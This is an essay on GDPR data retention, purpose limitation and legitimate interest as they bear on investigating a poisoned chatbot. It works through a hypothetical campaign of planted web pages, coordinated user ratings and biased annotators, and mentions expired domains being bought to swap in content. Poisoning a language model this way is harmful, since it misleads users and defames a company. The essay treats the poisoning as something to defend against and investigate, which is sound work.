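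The guidelines are a draft for consultation and don't cover data that an organisation already holds, so they don't directly settle the question for the 60 accounts or the 3 annotators.

People also have a right to know where a developer got their data. Article 14 requires a controller that didn't get the data from them directly to tell them the source. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, the EDPB accepts a public notice that lists the sources as completely as possible. CNIL's *AI system development* (2026) is more lenient and lets a developer with very many sources name categories and some main examples. Under Article 15, an individual can ask, and the developer must then provide any available information about the source, but a developer that never recorded the source's address has none to provide. These rights therefore give developers only a fairly weak reason to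 record origins.

Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a developer whose purpose doesn't require it to identify people need not keep or obtain identifiers solely to comply with the regulation. It then generally doesn't have to fulfil requests for access, correction or erasure, unless the person supplies enough information to be identified. So a developer cannot justify storing names by saying that somebody might one day ask for their data. But Article 11 doesn't require it to discard identifiers that it needs for another purpose, such as investigating poisoning. If it keeps them, it has to answer the requests, which gives a developer that wants to avoid that work a reason to cut the link between records and people.

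### What the security agencies recommend

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security* with the FBI, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It mainly advises organisations that use AI in their operations, such as defence contractors. It recommends recording where data came from in a signed ledger where people can add entries but not change or remove them. It also recommends that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision. Digital fingerprints taken when the data first arrive would reveal later tampering.

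The agencies also explain why crawl dates matter. Some public datasets are lists of links, and some of the linked domains have expired. An attacker can buy those domains and replace their content, in one case for as little as $60. The crawl date would help an investigator work out whether a page came from the old owner or the new one.

A ledger that nobody can alter appears to break the storage limitation principle, and the NSA and its partners concede that organisations may need to delete older material. The developer can avoid most of the problem by putting only fingerprints, dates and record numbers in the ledger and keeping names and text in ordinary storage, where it can erase them. The fingerprint of a deleted page reveals very little to someone who doesn't already have the page.

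In the same advice, the agencies say that organisations should check data before taking them in and should not store anything suspicious. This protects the model but discards the evidence of an attempted attack. A developer that followed the advice literally would lose the first 30 copies of the false claim because of the advice, not because of privacy law. Keeping suspicious pages in quarantine for a limited time would protect the model and preserve the evidence.

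### What developers keep now

Under Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers its consumer products, the company removes a chat from its storage within 30 days after a user deletes it. Chats that users allow Anthropic to train on may stay in its training systems, de-identified, for up to five years. Anthropic also keeps feedback for five years, down from ten under an earlier policy. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* sets a default of 18 months for ordinary chats, and up to three years for chats and feedback that human reviewers have seen, even if the user deletes their activity. In *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises to delete a chat within 30 days of the user's request, unless it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account, or needs it for security or legal reasons, such as a court order of the kind it has faced. The differences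 suggest that the companies largely choose these periods themselves.

Some of the companies also detach feedback from the person who gave it. Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID before it uses consumer feedback. For business products, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, it also removes the customer's ID and does not combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. Google keeps reviewed feedback disconnected from the user's account.

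In the voting-machine case, detachment would leave the developer with 60 conversations, each with a thumbs-up. The developer could still find out what shaped the model by reading them, dropping them from the training data and testing whether the false claim faded. But it would mostly be unable to find out who was responsible. It couldn't tell whether the ratings came from 60 people or from one person with 60 accounts, because it couldn't compare the accounts' creation dates or IP addresses, or look at what else they had approved. It also couldn't suspend any of them. Detachment doesn't fully protect the user either, who may have typed their own name into the chat.

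As a compromise, a developer can replace each account number with a code calculated from the number and a secret key. The same account always gets the same code, so an investigator can see that one code approved nine such answers in an hour without learning whose account it is. A separate team holds the key, looks up an account only when the evidence justifies it, and destroys the key after a fixed period. But the code links everything one person has rated, so a leak would expose more than a leak of unlinked ratings would.

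All three companies reserve the right to keep some data longer for security or to deal with abuse, and a poisoning investigation would probably qualify. But that helps only if the developer becomes suspicious before the ordinary retention period ends. Anthropic keeps chats for up to two years if its automated systems flag them as breaking its rules, and it keeps the scores those systems assign for up to seven years. Those systems would be unlikely to flag a polite question about a voting-machine maker followed by a thumbs-up.

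### When someone asks for erasure

Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased, and someone who has planted data can use that right too. Erasure could then remove the evidence while the data still affect the model. Anthropic, for example, tells users that deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but that the data remain in models it has already trained and in training runs under way.

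The right applies only in certain cases, such as when the developer no longer needs the data or has processed them unlawfully, or when the user withdraws consent and no other legal basis remains. It also applies when a person objects to the processing and the developer has no overriding grounds to continue. During an active investigation, the developer can argue that it still needs the records of the 60 accounts and that its reasons outweigh the objection. That argument is much weaker before the developer suspects anything, and a careful manipulator would send the request then.

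Article 17(3) also lists exceptions, and security investigations are not among them. A developer would have to fit its case under one of these:

- **Legal claims.** This is probably the most useful exception. The voting-machine maker might sue for defamation, and the developer would then need to show where its chatbot got the story. It might also have a claim against the platform that supplied the annotators. The ICO advises organisations to consider possible future claims, but to delete whatever could not be relevant to one, and to delete the rest once a claim can no longer arise.
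- **Legal obligation.** This works only if EU or national law actually requires the developer to keep the record.
- **Research.** The exception applies where erasure would seriously impair the research, and it comes with safeguards. It suits a university studying manipulation campaigns better than a company building a case against particular users.
- **Freedom of expression.** A journalist exposing the campaign could rely on this more easily than the developer could.

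CNIL's advice on erasure gives developers an incentive to delete training data they might otherwise keep for audits. When someone exercises their rights over a model that falls under the GDPR, CNIL expects the developer by default to retrain the model if it still holds the training data. If retraining would be disproportionate, the developer may filter the model's answers instead. Deleting the training data therefore lets a developer avoid the more expensive duty to retrain.

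### A retention schedule for the planted claim

The ICO's *Retention* guidance calls for a schedule that records how long an organisation keeps each category of personal information, and why. The schedule below covers the voting-machine case. Its retention periods are illustrative, because the GDPR sets none. They assume that feedback enters a new model within six months, and that people usually discover a planted claim within a year of the model's release.

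| Record | Use in tracing | Treatment | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page text, as the model saw it | Finding the claim; testing what happens without it | Keep, apart from working datasets | One year after the release of the last model to use it; five years at most |
| Page address, crawl date, fingerprint | Showing what was on the page and when | Keep | As for page text |
| Byline | Weak evidence, and may name a victim | Leave in the page; build no index of authors | As for page text |
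| Contact details on the page | Connecting the 40 sites | Pseudonymise with consistent codes | As for page text |
| Registered owner of a site | Connecting the 40 sites | Look up for suspect sites only | Until the case closes |
| Rating and conversation | Showing which answers users rewarded | Pseudonymise with a code for each account | Three years |
| Key that turns codes back into accounts | Acting against an account | Keep separately; two people approve each use | 18 months |
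| IP addresses and login times | Spotting a shared operator | Keep briefly, then delete | 90 days |
| Annotator's number and rankings | Comparing annotators | Keep; names stay with the platform | Three years; names for 18 months |
| Investigator's note | Recording a suspicion | Keep, marked as an opinion | Until the case closes and legal claims expire |

If the developer discovered the claim eight months after the ratings, it would still have every record except the IP addresses and login times. It might decide that 90 days is too short a period for keeping those, and it would justify a longer one by showing that past campaigns were discovered later than that. After 20 months it could still see that a few codes behaved alike and discard their ratings, but it could no longer suspend the accounts. Whether the annotators' names are kept depends on the platform, so the developer should write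 the 18-month retention period into the contract.

Once there is a real suspicion, the developer should suspend its ordinary deletion schedule for the records concerned. In the ICO's example, the pub keeps its footage after someone reports a crime, until the police have had time to collect it. The developer could likewise stop deleting records of the 250 pages, the 60 accounts and the 3 annotators. It would also need a comparison group of ordinary users, but the coded records are enough for that group.

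Some of the 60 will turn out to be innocent. The ICO gives the example of a debt collector that gathers information on several people with similar names while looking for one debtor. When the collector rules somebody out, it should delete most of their data and keep only enough to avoid chasing them again. For a cleared account, a code, a date and the word "cleared" would be enough. While a suspicion is still open, the investigator should record that it is an opinion, who formed it and when, and what evidence it rests on. Otherwise, a colleague who finds the note a year later may take it for a fact.

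## May data collected for training be reused to investigate it?

Under purpose limitation, a developer may not use even lawfully kept records in ways that are incompatible with its reasons for collecting them. In the voting-machine case, the developer crawled the 250 pages to train a model and collected the 60 users' ratings and the 3 annotators' rankings to improve the model's answers. It now wants to use all of these records to investigate a planted claim.

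### Three readings of an audit

The developer could argue that the investigation is part of the original purpose. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (*Digi*, 2022) that compatibility must be assessed only if the later purpose differs from the original one. So if a developer told users when it collected their ratings that it would check the ratings for manipulation, it doesn't have to show that the check is compatible with the original purpose.

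The CJEU also requires a controller to decide on its purposes by the time it collects the data, and to state them clearly. Adding "investigating poisoning" to a privacy policy now would therefore cover ratings collected afterwards, but not those the developer already holds. A vague purpose such as "improving our services" wouldn't help much either, because few users would take it to include comparing their IP addresses with other people's.

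If the investigation is a different purpose, it may still be a compatible one. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors for deciding this:

1. any link between the original purpose and the new one;
2. the context in which the controller collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned;
3. the nature of the data, especially whether they include special categories or criminal convictions;
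4. the possible consequences for those people;
5. safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

The list is not exhaustive, and the GDPR doesn't say how much each factor counts.

Finally, the investigation may be incompatible with the purpose for which the data was collected. The developer would then need consent from the people whose data it is, or an EU or national law that allows the reuse for an aim such as public security. Consent is of little use in a poisoning case, because whoever planted the claim would refuse and the request would warn them.

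Different readings of the law can apply at different stages of one audit, because removing a page from a dataset and suspending a user are different uses of the records.

### What happened in *Digi*

Digi is one of Hungary's leading internet and television providers. After a server failure in April 2018, it copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It should have deleted the copy once it had fixed the fault but, by its own account, overlooked this. In September 2019 an "ethical hacker" gained access to data on about 322,000 people and sent Digi a line from the test database as proof. Digi fixed the vulnerability, deleted the database and reported the breach. Hungary's privacy regulator fined it 100 million forints (about €248,000) for breaching purpose limitation and storage limitation.

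The CJEU treated the copying as further processing, even though Digi already held the data. Digi had collected the data to conclude and perform subscription contracts, and had copied them to run tests and correct errors. The court found a specific link between these purposes, because errors in the subscriber database could disrupt the service customers had signed up for. Customers could also expect this kind of use. Nothing in the file suggested that the data were sensitive or that the copying itself had harmed anyone. The court left the final assessment to the Hungarian judges, but clearly thought the reuse could be compatible with the original purpose.

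Digi did worse on storage, because it had no reason to keep the copy once the tests and corrections were over. The court considered it irrelevant that Digi had kept the copy by mistake.

According to Halász in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the Budapest court then annulled the finding on purpose limitation but upheld the finding on storage limitation, and the regulator reduced the fine to 80 million forints. The court also thought that meeting even one of the five factors might be enough. A developer shouldn't rely on that, because the CJEU told controllers to take all five into account, and the Irish regulator doesn't have to follow a Hungarian court.

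### Is a poisoning investigation like correcting an error?

The comparison is apt in one respect. When a chatbot repeats a false claim, the developer repairs the fault much as Digi did, by testing, finding the cause and correcting it. Using training data to repair the training is at least as close to the original purpose as Digi's tests were to its contracts. The repair also has little effect on the people in the records, since the author of a deleted page loses only a place in a training set.

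The comparison with Digi is weaker when the developer is looking for culprits. Digi's customers hadn't caused the server failure, and the company wasn't trying to learn anything about them. In a poisoning investigation, the people in the records are potential suspects. Digi's repair also benefited the customers whose data it used, whereas a blogger whose page the developer crawled may never have used the chatbot.

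The developer could reply that the error may come back unless it finds the source. That is a good reason to check whether the 60 accounts act together, which the developer can do with coded records. It is a weaker reason to suspend an account or report an annotator to the platform. Those steps may prevent future errors, but they are decisions about particular people, and nothing in *Digi* suggests that the purpose of correcting errors covers them. The developer should assess them as serving a separate purpose.

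The storage ruling applies however the developer classifies the investigation. If the developer copies the 250 pages, the ratings and the IP addresses into a case file, then forgets to delete the file when it is no longer needed, it will repeat Digi's mistake with more damaging data.

### The five factors applied

| Factor | 250 web pages | 60 users' feedback | 3 annotators' records |
|---|---|---|---|
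| Link | Close for removing the claim; weaker for investigating authors | Close for discarding manipulated ratings; weaker for suspending users | Close for checking rankings; weaker for disciplining workers |
| Context | Usually no relationship; many authors don't know about the crawl | Direct relationship; much depends on what the developer told users | Paid work through a platform; workers expect quality checks |
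| Nature | May reveal political opinions | Chats can contain almost anything | Mostly ordinary work records |
| Consequences | Slight if a page is dropped; serious if its author is accused | Possible loss of an account | Possible loss of income |
| Safeguards | Search by text and address; build no index of authors | Coded accounts, with the key held separately | Numbers instead of names; let the worker respond |
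| Likely result | Compatible for repair; doubtful for identifying authors | Compatible for analysing coded ratings; doubtful for suspensions without earlier notice | Compatible for checking rankings; doubtful for dismissal without earlier notice |

For the web pages, context is the main difficulty. The EDPB notes in its draft web-scraping guidelines that people publish material for one purpose and may not know that a developer has scraped it for another. A notice alone isn't enough to make them expect it. The EDPB adds that indiscriminate collection can make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves, partly because an AI model might be used to identify anonymous writers. If a developer compiled files on everyone who writes about voting machines, those people would have good reason to feel watched.

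The developer collected users' records for different purposes. It collected ratings to learn which answers people prefer, and 60 ratings from one operator misrepresent that, so discarding them serves the original purpose. It may have collected IP addresses and login times to keep the service secure. If it said so at the time, checking them for coordinated abuse could also fall within the original purpose. The developer therefore has to know why it collected each field, as well as how long it may keep the data.

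Checking the annotators' rankings is very close to the purpose for which the developer bought them, but the annotators have the most to lose. The platform probably collected their names to manage and pay them, so if the developer asks for those names, the platform has to decide whether sharing them is compatible with that purpose.

### When an audit counts as scientific research

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR presumes that reusing data for scientific research is compatible with the original purpose, provided that the controller adopts the safeguards that Article 89(1) requires. The controller then doesn't have to assess the five factors of the compatibility test. According to the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), the presumption also applies when one controller gives data to another for the second controller's own research.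 The developer could therefore share its feedback logs with a university without either of them running the test.

The presumption doesn't settle whether the processing is lawful. A controller can often keep relying on its original legal basis, especially if that was legitimate interest, where research carries considerable weight in the balancing test. The EDPB warns that consent may not extend to the new use in the same way. If users agreed only to let the developer train on their chats, the developer may need fresh consent, or another legal basis, before a university studies the chats.

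The GDPR's recitals interpret research broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work, but the EDPB limits the special rules to research that is "genuinely scientific". It proposes six factors for recognising such research. Research that meets all six is presumed to qualify. Otherwise the controller must justify the label, which is easier the more factors are present. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, points out that the GDPR itself contains no presumption based on these factors, so a court might take a different view.

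Three projects could use the records in the voting-machine case. A university could study how coordinated ratings change chatbots, the developer could hire an outside auditor to establish what caused the false claim, and the developer's own security team could investigate.

| EDPB factor | University study | Outside audit | Internal investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodical and systematic approach | Yes, with a research plan | Usually, if the auditor sets its method in advance | Partly; retraining tests are systematic, but following up leads may not be |
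| Ethical standards of the field | Yes, with ethical review | Only if the auditor adopts research standards | Rarely |
| Verifiability and transparency | Yes, if others can examine the methods and results | Only if the contract allows publication | Usually not; the findings stay confidential |
| Autonomy and independence | Yes, unless the developer can block publication | Partly; the auditor is qualified, but the client chose the question | Usually not; managers direct the work |
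| Aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing | Yes | Possibly, if the audit is meant to inform the public | Usually not; the aim is to fix a product and stop abuse |
| Potential to add knowledge or apply it in new ways | Yes | Possibly, if it tests a new method or form of attack | Possibly, but only as a by-product |

The university study should qualify. Whether the audit does depends more on the auditor's contract than on its reputation. An auditor has a good case if it chooses its own questions, submits its plan for ethical review and can publish without permission. The case is poor if the auditor is writing a confidential report for the developer's lawyers, however rigorous the work.

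An internal investigation would not ordinarily qualify as scientific research. The EDPB gives the example of a retailer that studies its customers' purchases to plan its marketing. That study doesn't qualify because it is unpublished, involves no independent researchers and serves only the company. An investigation into data poisoning has a better claim to benefit society, but it shares most of those features.

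A company's work can still qualify as research. In another of the EDPB's examples, an AI start-up works with a university to study bias in generative models, obtains ethical approval and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. The project qualifies even though the start-up may also use the results commercially. A developer could set up a study of poisoning in the same way, alongside its internal investigation.

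It couldn't then use the study as evidence against the 60 users, because the presumption doesn't cover suspending accounts. The EDPB requires a controller that collected data for research to apply the five-factor test before using them for something else. One safeguard it suggests is a promise that the results won't be used to affect the people studied. A team that made this promise would have to leave the suspensions to someone else, who would work from other records.

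### Safeguards for each project

Article 89(1) requires researchers to use anonymous data when that is enough for their research. If they need to follow an account over time, the EDPB expects them to use pseudonymised data, and directly identifying data only where strictly necessary. The university would therefore receive coded ratings, and the developer would keep the key to the codes.

In one of the EDPB's examples, a public agency lets approved researchers study coded records about school pupils in a secure online environment. The researchers sign confidentiality agreements and can download aggregate results but no personal data. The university could examine the feedback logs on the same terms, with a contractual ban on trying to identify anyone.

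The researchers must also consider how their work could harm the people in the data. The EDPB's list of possible harms includes defamation, stigmatisation and damage to reputation. Publishing a list of suspected propaganda sites could cause all three if it includes innocent sites. The researchers could avoid most of that risk by reporting only how many sites acted together, and they would need much stronger evidence to name them.

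An outside audit that qualifies as research needs the same protections. If it doesn't qualify, and wasn't one of the purposes the data was originally collected for, it has to pass the five-factor test, as the internal investigation does. Safeguards are one of those factors, so coded accounts and restricted access are still worthwhile. An internal team that unmasks an account should give its holder a chance to respond before a suspension becomes permanent.

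### The argument over the definition of research

The GDPR has no binding definition of scientific research, but the European Commission proposed one in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, explains that the proposal covers research that supports innovation, including technological development, even if the research serves a commercial interest. The research must still aim to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing and follow ethical standards.

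The two members of the European Parliament leading work on the proposal disagree about how to define research. Aura Salla favours a definition based on the OECD's template for research and development, while Marina Kaljurand would confine research to autonomous work in the public interest. Some amendments from other members would expressly include training and testing AI systems, and others would expressly exclude them. A developer's internal investigation that tests a new way of detecting poisoning would be more likely to count as research under Salla's definition than under Kaljurand's, where it would have little chance.

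The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, has considered a definition closer to the EDPB's factors. In a 2026 note, its presidency proposed principles that include independence, methodical work and verifiable results, and confirmed that research would need no separate compatibility test. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026) and must now negotiate with the Parliament. In late November, Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* called for the definition to include reproducibility research, which checks earlier results. That would help an auditor who repeats a developer's tests and finds nothing new, because the EDPB's sixth factor favours research that could add something new.

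### Could the developer use an AI sandbox?

Article 59 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, also allows companies to reuse personal data they collected for other purposes if they do so in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting where they develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act as amended in July 2026, shows that the Act leaves the GDPR unchanged except through Articles 4a and 59. The European Commission's *Recital 140* describes Article 59 as a legal basis under Article 6(4) of the GDPR, so it is one of the laws that can permit reuse without a compatibility test.

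Under the European Commission's *Article 59*, the text currently in force, companies may reuse the data only to develop, train and test AI systems that safeguard a substantial public interest in one or more of these areas:

- public safety and public health;
- the environment, including climate change and biodiversity;
- energy sustainability;
- the safety and resilience of transport, critical infrastructure and networks;
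- the efficiency and quality of public administration and public services.

Elections and the reliability of public information aren't on the list. The developer might argue that false claims about voting machines threaten public safety, but the listed areas describe the AI system's purpose, and a general-purpose chatbot isn't built to protect the public. A chatbot that answers voters' questions for an election authority would fit better, under public services. A hospital's diagnostic system with poisoned training data might also fit. If the developer is building a detection tool to help protect critical infrastructure from manipulation, it could also present that tool as the system under development.

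Even then, the project must meet every other condition in Article 59. The data must be necessary to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, and anonymous or synthetic data must not be an adequate substitute. Those requirements include protection against data poisoning, which helps the hospital but not the developer of a chatbot that the Act doesn't class as high-risk.

The remaining conditions make the sandbox better suited to repairing a model than to finding a culprit. The company must keep the data in an isolated environment and delete them when its participation ends or their retention period runs out, whichever comes first. It can't share personal data created in the sandbox with anyone outside, which would include a note that two accounts have the same operator. The processing must not lead to any measure or decision affecting the people whose data are used. The hospital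 could use the sandbox to find and remove poisoned records, but it couldn't use the results to dismiss the employee who entered them.

A company also has to be admitted to a sandbox. The EDPS (2026), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, notes that under the draft sandbox rules, authorities select applications and may give priority to certain sectors each year. A developer whose chatbot is already repeating a false claim would probably need to start fixing the chatbot before an authority had decided whether to admit the developer.

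## When does a legitimate interest justify tracing contributors?

Even if an investigation is compatible with the original purpose, it needs a legal basis, and a private developer will usually rely on legitimate interest. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interest, adopted in final form on 10 November 2026, set three conditions:

1. The controller or a third party is pursuing a legitimate interest.
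2. The controller needs to process the personal data to pursue it.
3. The interests, rights and freedoms of the people concerned don't outweigh it.

The controller should assess all three before it starts, and record its reasoning. Under the EDPB's 2024 draft guidelines, each purpose also needs its own assessment. In the voting-machine case, the developer therefore needs separate assessments for deleting pages, suspending users and reporting annotators, rather than one for the whole investigation, because these actions serve different purposes.

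### Is finding the source of a planted claim a legitimate interest?

A legitimate interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real when the data is processed. The EDPB's draft gives two examples that fail. A neighbourhood group wants to install cameras "for the greater good of society" but names no safety problem, so its interest is too vague. A newspaper builds a database of former subscribers in case it ever launches another magazine, so its interest is hypothetical. A developer that wants to "keep AI trustworthy" would also have too vague an interest. Finding out why its chatbot accuses a company of fraud, and preventing a repeat, is a much more specific interest.

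In *Asociaţia de Proprietari* (2019), a case about cameras in a Romanian apartment building, the Court of Justice held that owners don't necessarily have to show that someone has already harmed people or property there. A developer should likewise be able to justify keeping records before an attack with evidence that poisoning is a real threat to models like its own, even though the newspaper example might seem to rule this out.

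No EU court or regulator appears to have ruled on an investigation into poisoned training data, so the developer has to argue by analogy. Recital 49 of the GDPR recognises a legitimate interest in processing that is strictly necessary and proportionate for network and information security. Its examples include stopping malicious code and denial-of-service attacks. The recital would fit well if someone had broken into the developer's servers and altered a dataset, but it fits the 250 pages less well because the sites published those pages and the developer's own crawler collected them.

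*Breyer* (C-582/14), the case that treated IP addresses as personal data, also dealt with legitimate interest. German law allowed website operators to keep visitors' data without consent only to provide the service or charge for it. The Court of Justice found the law too restrictive, because the federal institutions that ran the websites could have a legitimate interest in keeping them working. But it didn't decide whether that interest outweighed visitors' rights. In 2017 Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent the case back to a lower court, which had made no findings about the seriousness of the threat of attack. The government didn't log addresses on many of its sites, because nobody was attacking them. A developer should therefore expect to show which of its data sources attackers are likely to target.

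The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* on AI models, from December 2024, comes a little closer. Its examples of possible legitimate interests include developing an AI system to detect fraudulent content or behaviour, and improving threat detection in an information system. Both examples use AI for defence, though, whereas here the AI model is the target.

Perhaps the closest analogy comes from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under the EDPB's guidelines on that law, legitimate interest may support a platform's voluntary investigations to detect illegal content, as an EDPB (2026) consultation report notes. Such a platform also searches its users' contributions without a court order. The analogy is weaker if the planted claim is false but not illegal.

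If the security argument fails, the developer can still rely on product improvement. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice didn't rule out product improvement as a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could outweigh the rights of Facebook's users, given how much data Meta was processing. The first condition is therefore fairly easy to meet. Whether the developer relies on security or product improvement will matter more in the balancing test.

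### Whose interest is it?

According to the EDPB's draft, a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f) must belong to the controller or a specific third party, so a general public interest such as protecting elections does not qualify. A developer may mention that its investigation also benefits voters, but it has to start from an interest of its own or of someone it can identify.

A company can't simply adopt the interests of the police as its own. In *Meta*, the Court of Justice held that helping law enforcement prevent and prosecute crime is not, in principle, a legitimate interest of a business whose activity is essentially commercial.

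The voting-machine maker is a specific third party with an interest in the matter. In one of the EDPB's examples, a taxi passenger opens a door into a passing scooter, and the scooter's owner asks the taxi company who the passenger was. The company may be able to rely on the owner's interest in suing to justify naming the passenger. Similarly, a developer that knew who had planted the claim could consider giving the name to the voting-machine maker. But the developer may know only which page influenced its model, not who planted the claim there.

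### What else could the developer do?

Processing is necessary only if no less intrusive method would reasonably work just as well. The owners in the Romanian case had first installed a magnetic-card entry system, which hadn't prevented crime, and this helped to justify the cameras. A developer should likewise be able to show why searching by text and web address wasn't enough. A method that would miss half the campaign wouldn't work just as well, so the developer doesn't have to choose it.

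The rules on fraud prevention suggest how precisely the developer has to state its purpose. According to the National Law Review, the EDPB told controllers in its draft to specify the type of fraud they want to prevent and the data they need. For the developer, "detecting accounts that jointly reward false claims about one company" would be a better description than the vague "preventing abuse". It would justify examining ratings, creation dates and IP addresses, but not billing details.

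In *Meta*, the Court of Justice also told the German court to check whether Meta really needed data from outside Facebook to keep Facebook secure. An investigator who wants to look up the 60 users on social media would likewise have to show that the investigation needs that outside data.

### What goes into the balance?

Under the EDPB's draft, controllers should consider the nature of the data, the context, the consequences for people and their reasonable expectations. The aim is to avoid a disproportionate effect on them, so some effect is acceptable. In the Romanian case, the Court of Justice said that using data from non-public sources is a more serious intrusion, because the controller learns things about people's private lives that others don't know. By that reasoning, using a contributor's login history is more intrusive than using a public byline.

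Wery (2026) explains in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD* that the final guidelines are somewhat more favourable to controllers. Some legitimate interests now carry more weight than others, and controllers can count the benefits of the processing and the safeguards that the GDPR already requires. The developer could therefore count the benefit to the falsely accused company and to users whom the chatbot would otherwise mislead. It could also count its coded account numbers, even if the GDPR's rules on data protection by design already required them. Regulators should not unduly replace a controller's reasonable judgement with their own, although Wery considers it unclear how far that restraint goes.

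The case for processing weakens as the investigation moves from patterns to people. The likely results in the voting-machine case are as follows.

| | Patterns in the data | One operator, account or worker, unnamed | A named person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 sites | Justified | Justified where sites share rare traces | Seldom necessary, except for a lawsuit |
| 60 accounts | Justified with coded ratings | Justified with evidence of coordination | Seldom necessary, even to suspend an account |
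| 3 annotators | Justified as a quality check | Justified if a blind recheck confirms the problem | Possibly justified for the platform, once the worker has had a chance to respond |

### The sites and their authors

To keep the campaign out of the next crawl, the developer needs to know which sites share an operator. Traces that link them, such as a shared advertising code, are visible to anyone who visits the sites. An advertising code may point to one person, but comparing it across 40 suspect sites intrudes very little on them. The developer can then exclude the linked sites and watch for the same code on new ones.

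Knowing an operator's name adds little, because the developer can block an operator it knows only as "the owner of these 12 sites". A search for the owner's identity would therefore usually fail the necessity test, before the balancing test arose. The name may also be difficult to get, because domain registrars have mostly hidden individual owners from public searches since the GDPR took effect in 2018. The developer would have to ask the registrar, which would need its own legal basis for answering.

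A planned lawsuit changes this, because the claimant has to identify a defendant. Even then, the developer should name the suspected operator of the campaign rather than every author bylined on the 250 pages. Many of those authors may have believed the story they repeated, and they have a strong interest in not being accused of fraud or propaganda by a company they have never dealt with.

### The 60 accounts

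The developer's direct relationship with its users supports its claim to a legitimate interest. Recital 47 gives a client relationship as an example of where such an interest could exist. Users of an online service can also reasonably expect some checks for fake accounts, particularly if the privacy notice mentions them.

Contributors may not expect the developer to read their conversations. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Data Protection Board publishes draft guidelines on legitimate interest*, the EDPB warned in its draft that some security measures involve large-scale analysis of the content and metadata of people's communications, which can weigh heavily against the controller. The developer should therefore start with coded accounts that rated answers about the voting-machine maker, plus a comparison group. It should open full conversations only for accounts that appear to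 act together, and only if the ratings and login records do not settle the question.

Discarding the suspicious ratings hardly affects the users. Suspending an account affects its holder more, so the developer needs better evidence. Approving a false answer isn't enough, because the user may sincerely believe it, and the developer's interest in detecting manipulation doesn't extend to punishing mistaken opinions. Evidence of coordination would be much stronger, for example if 20 accounts created within an hour of each other rated the same answers in the same order.

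The developer still doesn't need anyone's real name. The team that holds the key can match a code to an account and disable the account without telling the investigators whose it is. Identifying the person would make sense only for a further step, such as a legal claim.

### The 3 annotators

The developer pays for accurate rankings, so it has an interest in checking them. It can start by giving the disputed answers to other annotators without saying why. It can also compare each annotator's rankings across subjects. A tired annotator would probably make mistakes everywhere, while someone promoting the claim would make them mainly on voting machines. An annotator who honestly believed the claim would show the same pattern, so the comparison can justify discarding rankings but can't prove misconduct.

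The balancing test is stricter here because the workers depend on the platform for income. They can't easily refuse monitoring, which also makes their consent an unreliable legal basis. The developer may not employ them, but they could lose their work if an important client complains.

Article 88 of the GDPR allows EU countries to adopt more specific rules on workers' data, by law or through collective agreements. Those rules must protect workers' dignity and fundamental rights, with particular attention to transparency and workplace monitoring. In a 2023 case about livestreamed school lessons in Germany (C-34/21), the Court of Justice held that national rules don't qualify if they merely repeat the GDPR's general conditions. The developer therefore has to check the law in each country where its annotators work.

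The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, has decided two important cases on monitoring employees. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), a company had read an employee's messages, including private ones to his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him. The court ruled that Romania had violated his right to private life because its courts hadn't properly examined whether the company had warned him about the extent of the monitoring, had good reasons for it or could have used less intrusive methods. In *López Ribalda v Spain* (2019), a supermarket was losing roughly €8,000 to €25,000 of stock a month and filmed its checkouts with hidden cameras for ten days. The court found no violation because the manager reasonably suspected serious misconduct and the losses were large, but it added that a slight suspicion wouldn't justify secret filming.

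These judgments suggest that a developer may analyse the rankings it bought, but that secretly monitoring three particular workers needs much more justification. A few bad rankings would probably not justify that monitoring. The developer would also have little reason to ask for screen recordings or private messages when it could get the answers ranked again.

The decision to dismiss should also involve a person. Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, and legitimate interest isn't one of its exceptions. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member countries had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a person to decide whether to suspend or end a platform worker's account. If the platform acts on a clustering program's output without examining the evidence, it risks breaking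 both rules.

### Does the developer have to warn its suspects?

A controller that relies on legitimate interest must tell people what the interest is. This can undermine an investigation, because someone who learns of it can delete evidence or move to new accounts. The GDPR's rules for this situation depend on where the data came from.

Article 14 covers data that the controller did not obtain from the person concerned, such as data from a crawled page or a site's registration record. The controller normally has to notify the person within a month. It can withhold this notice if giving it would likely make the purpose of the processing impossible to achieve or seriously impair it. It must then protect the person in other ways, including by publishing the information in general form. The developer could use this exception while it traces the 40 sites. The exception would end once giving notice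 could no longer damage the investigation.

Article 13, which covers data collected from the person, has no such exception. The developer must give people the information when it collects their data, and again before using the data for a new purpose, unless they already have it. Under the EU regulators' 2018 guidelines on transparency, data gathered by observing someone also count as collected from that person, so ratings and login records from the 60 users fall under Article 13. If the privacy notice never mentioned checks for manipulation, the developer would have to inform the users before starting the checks, which would warn the guilty ones.

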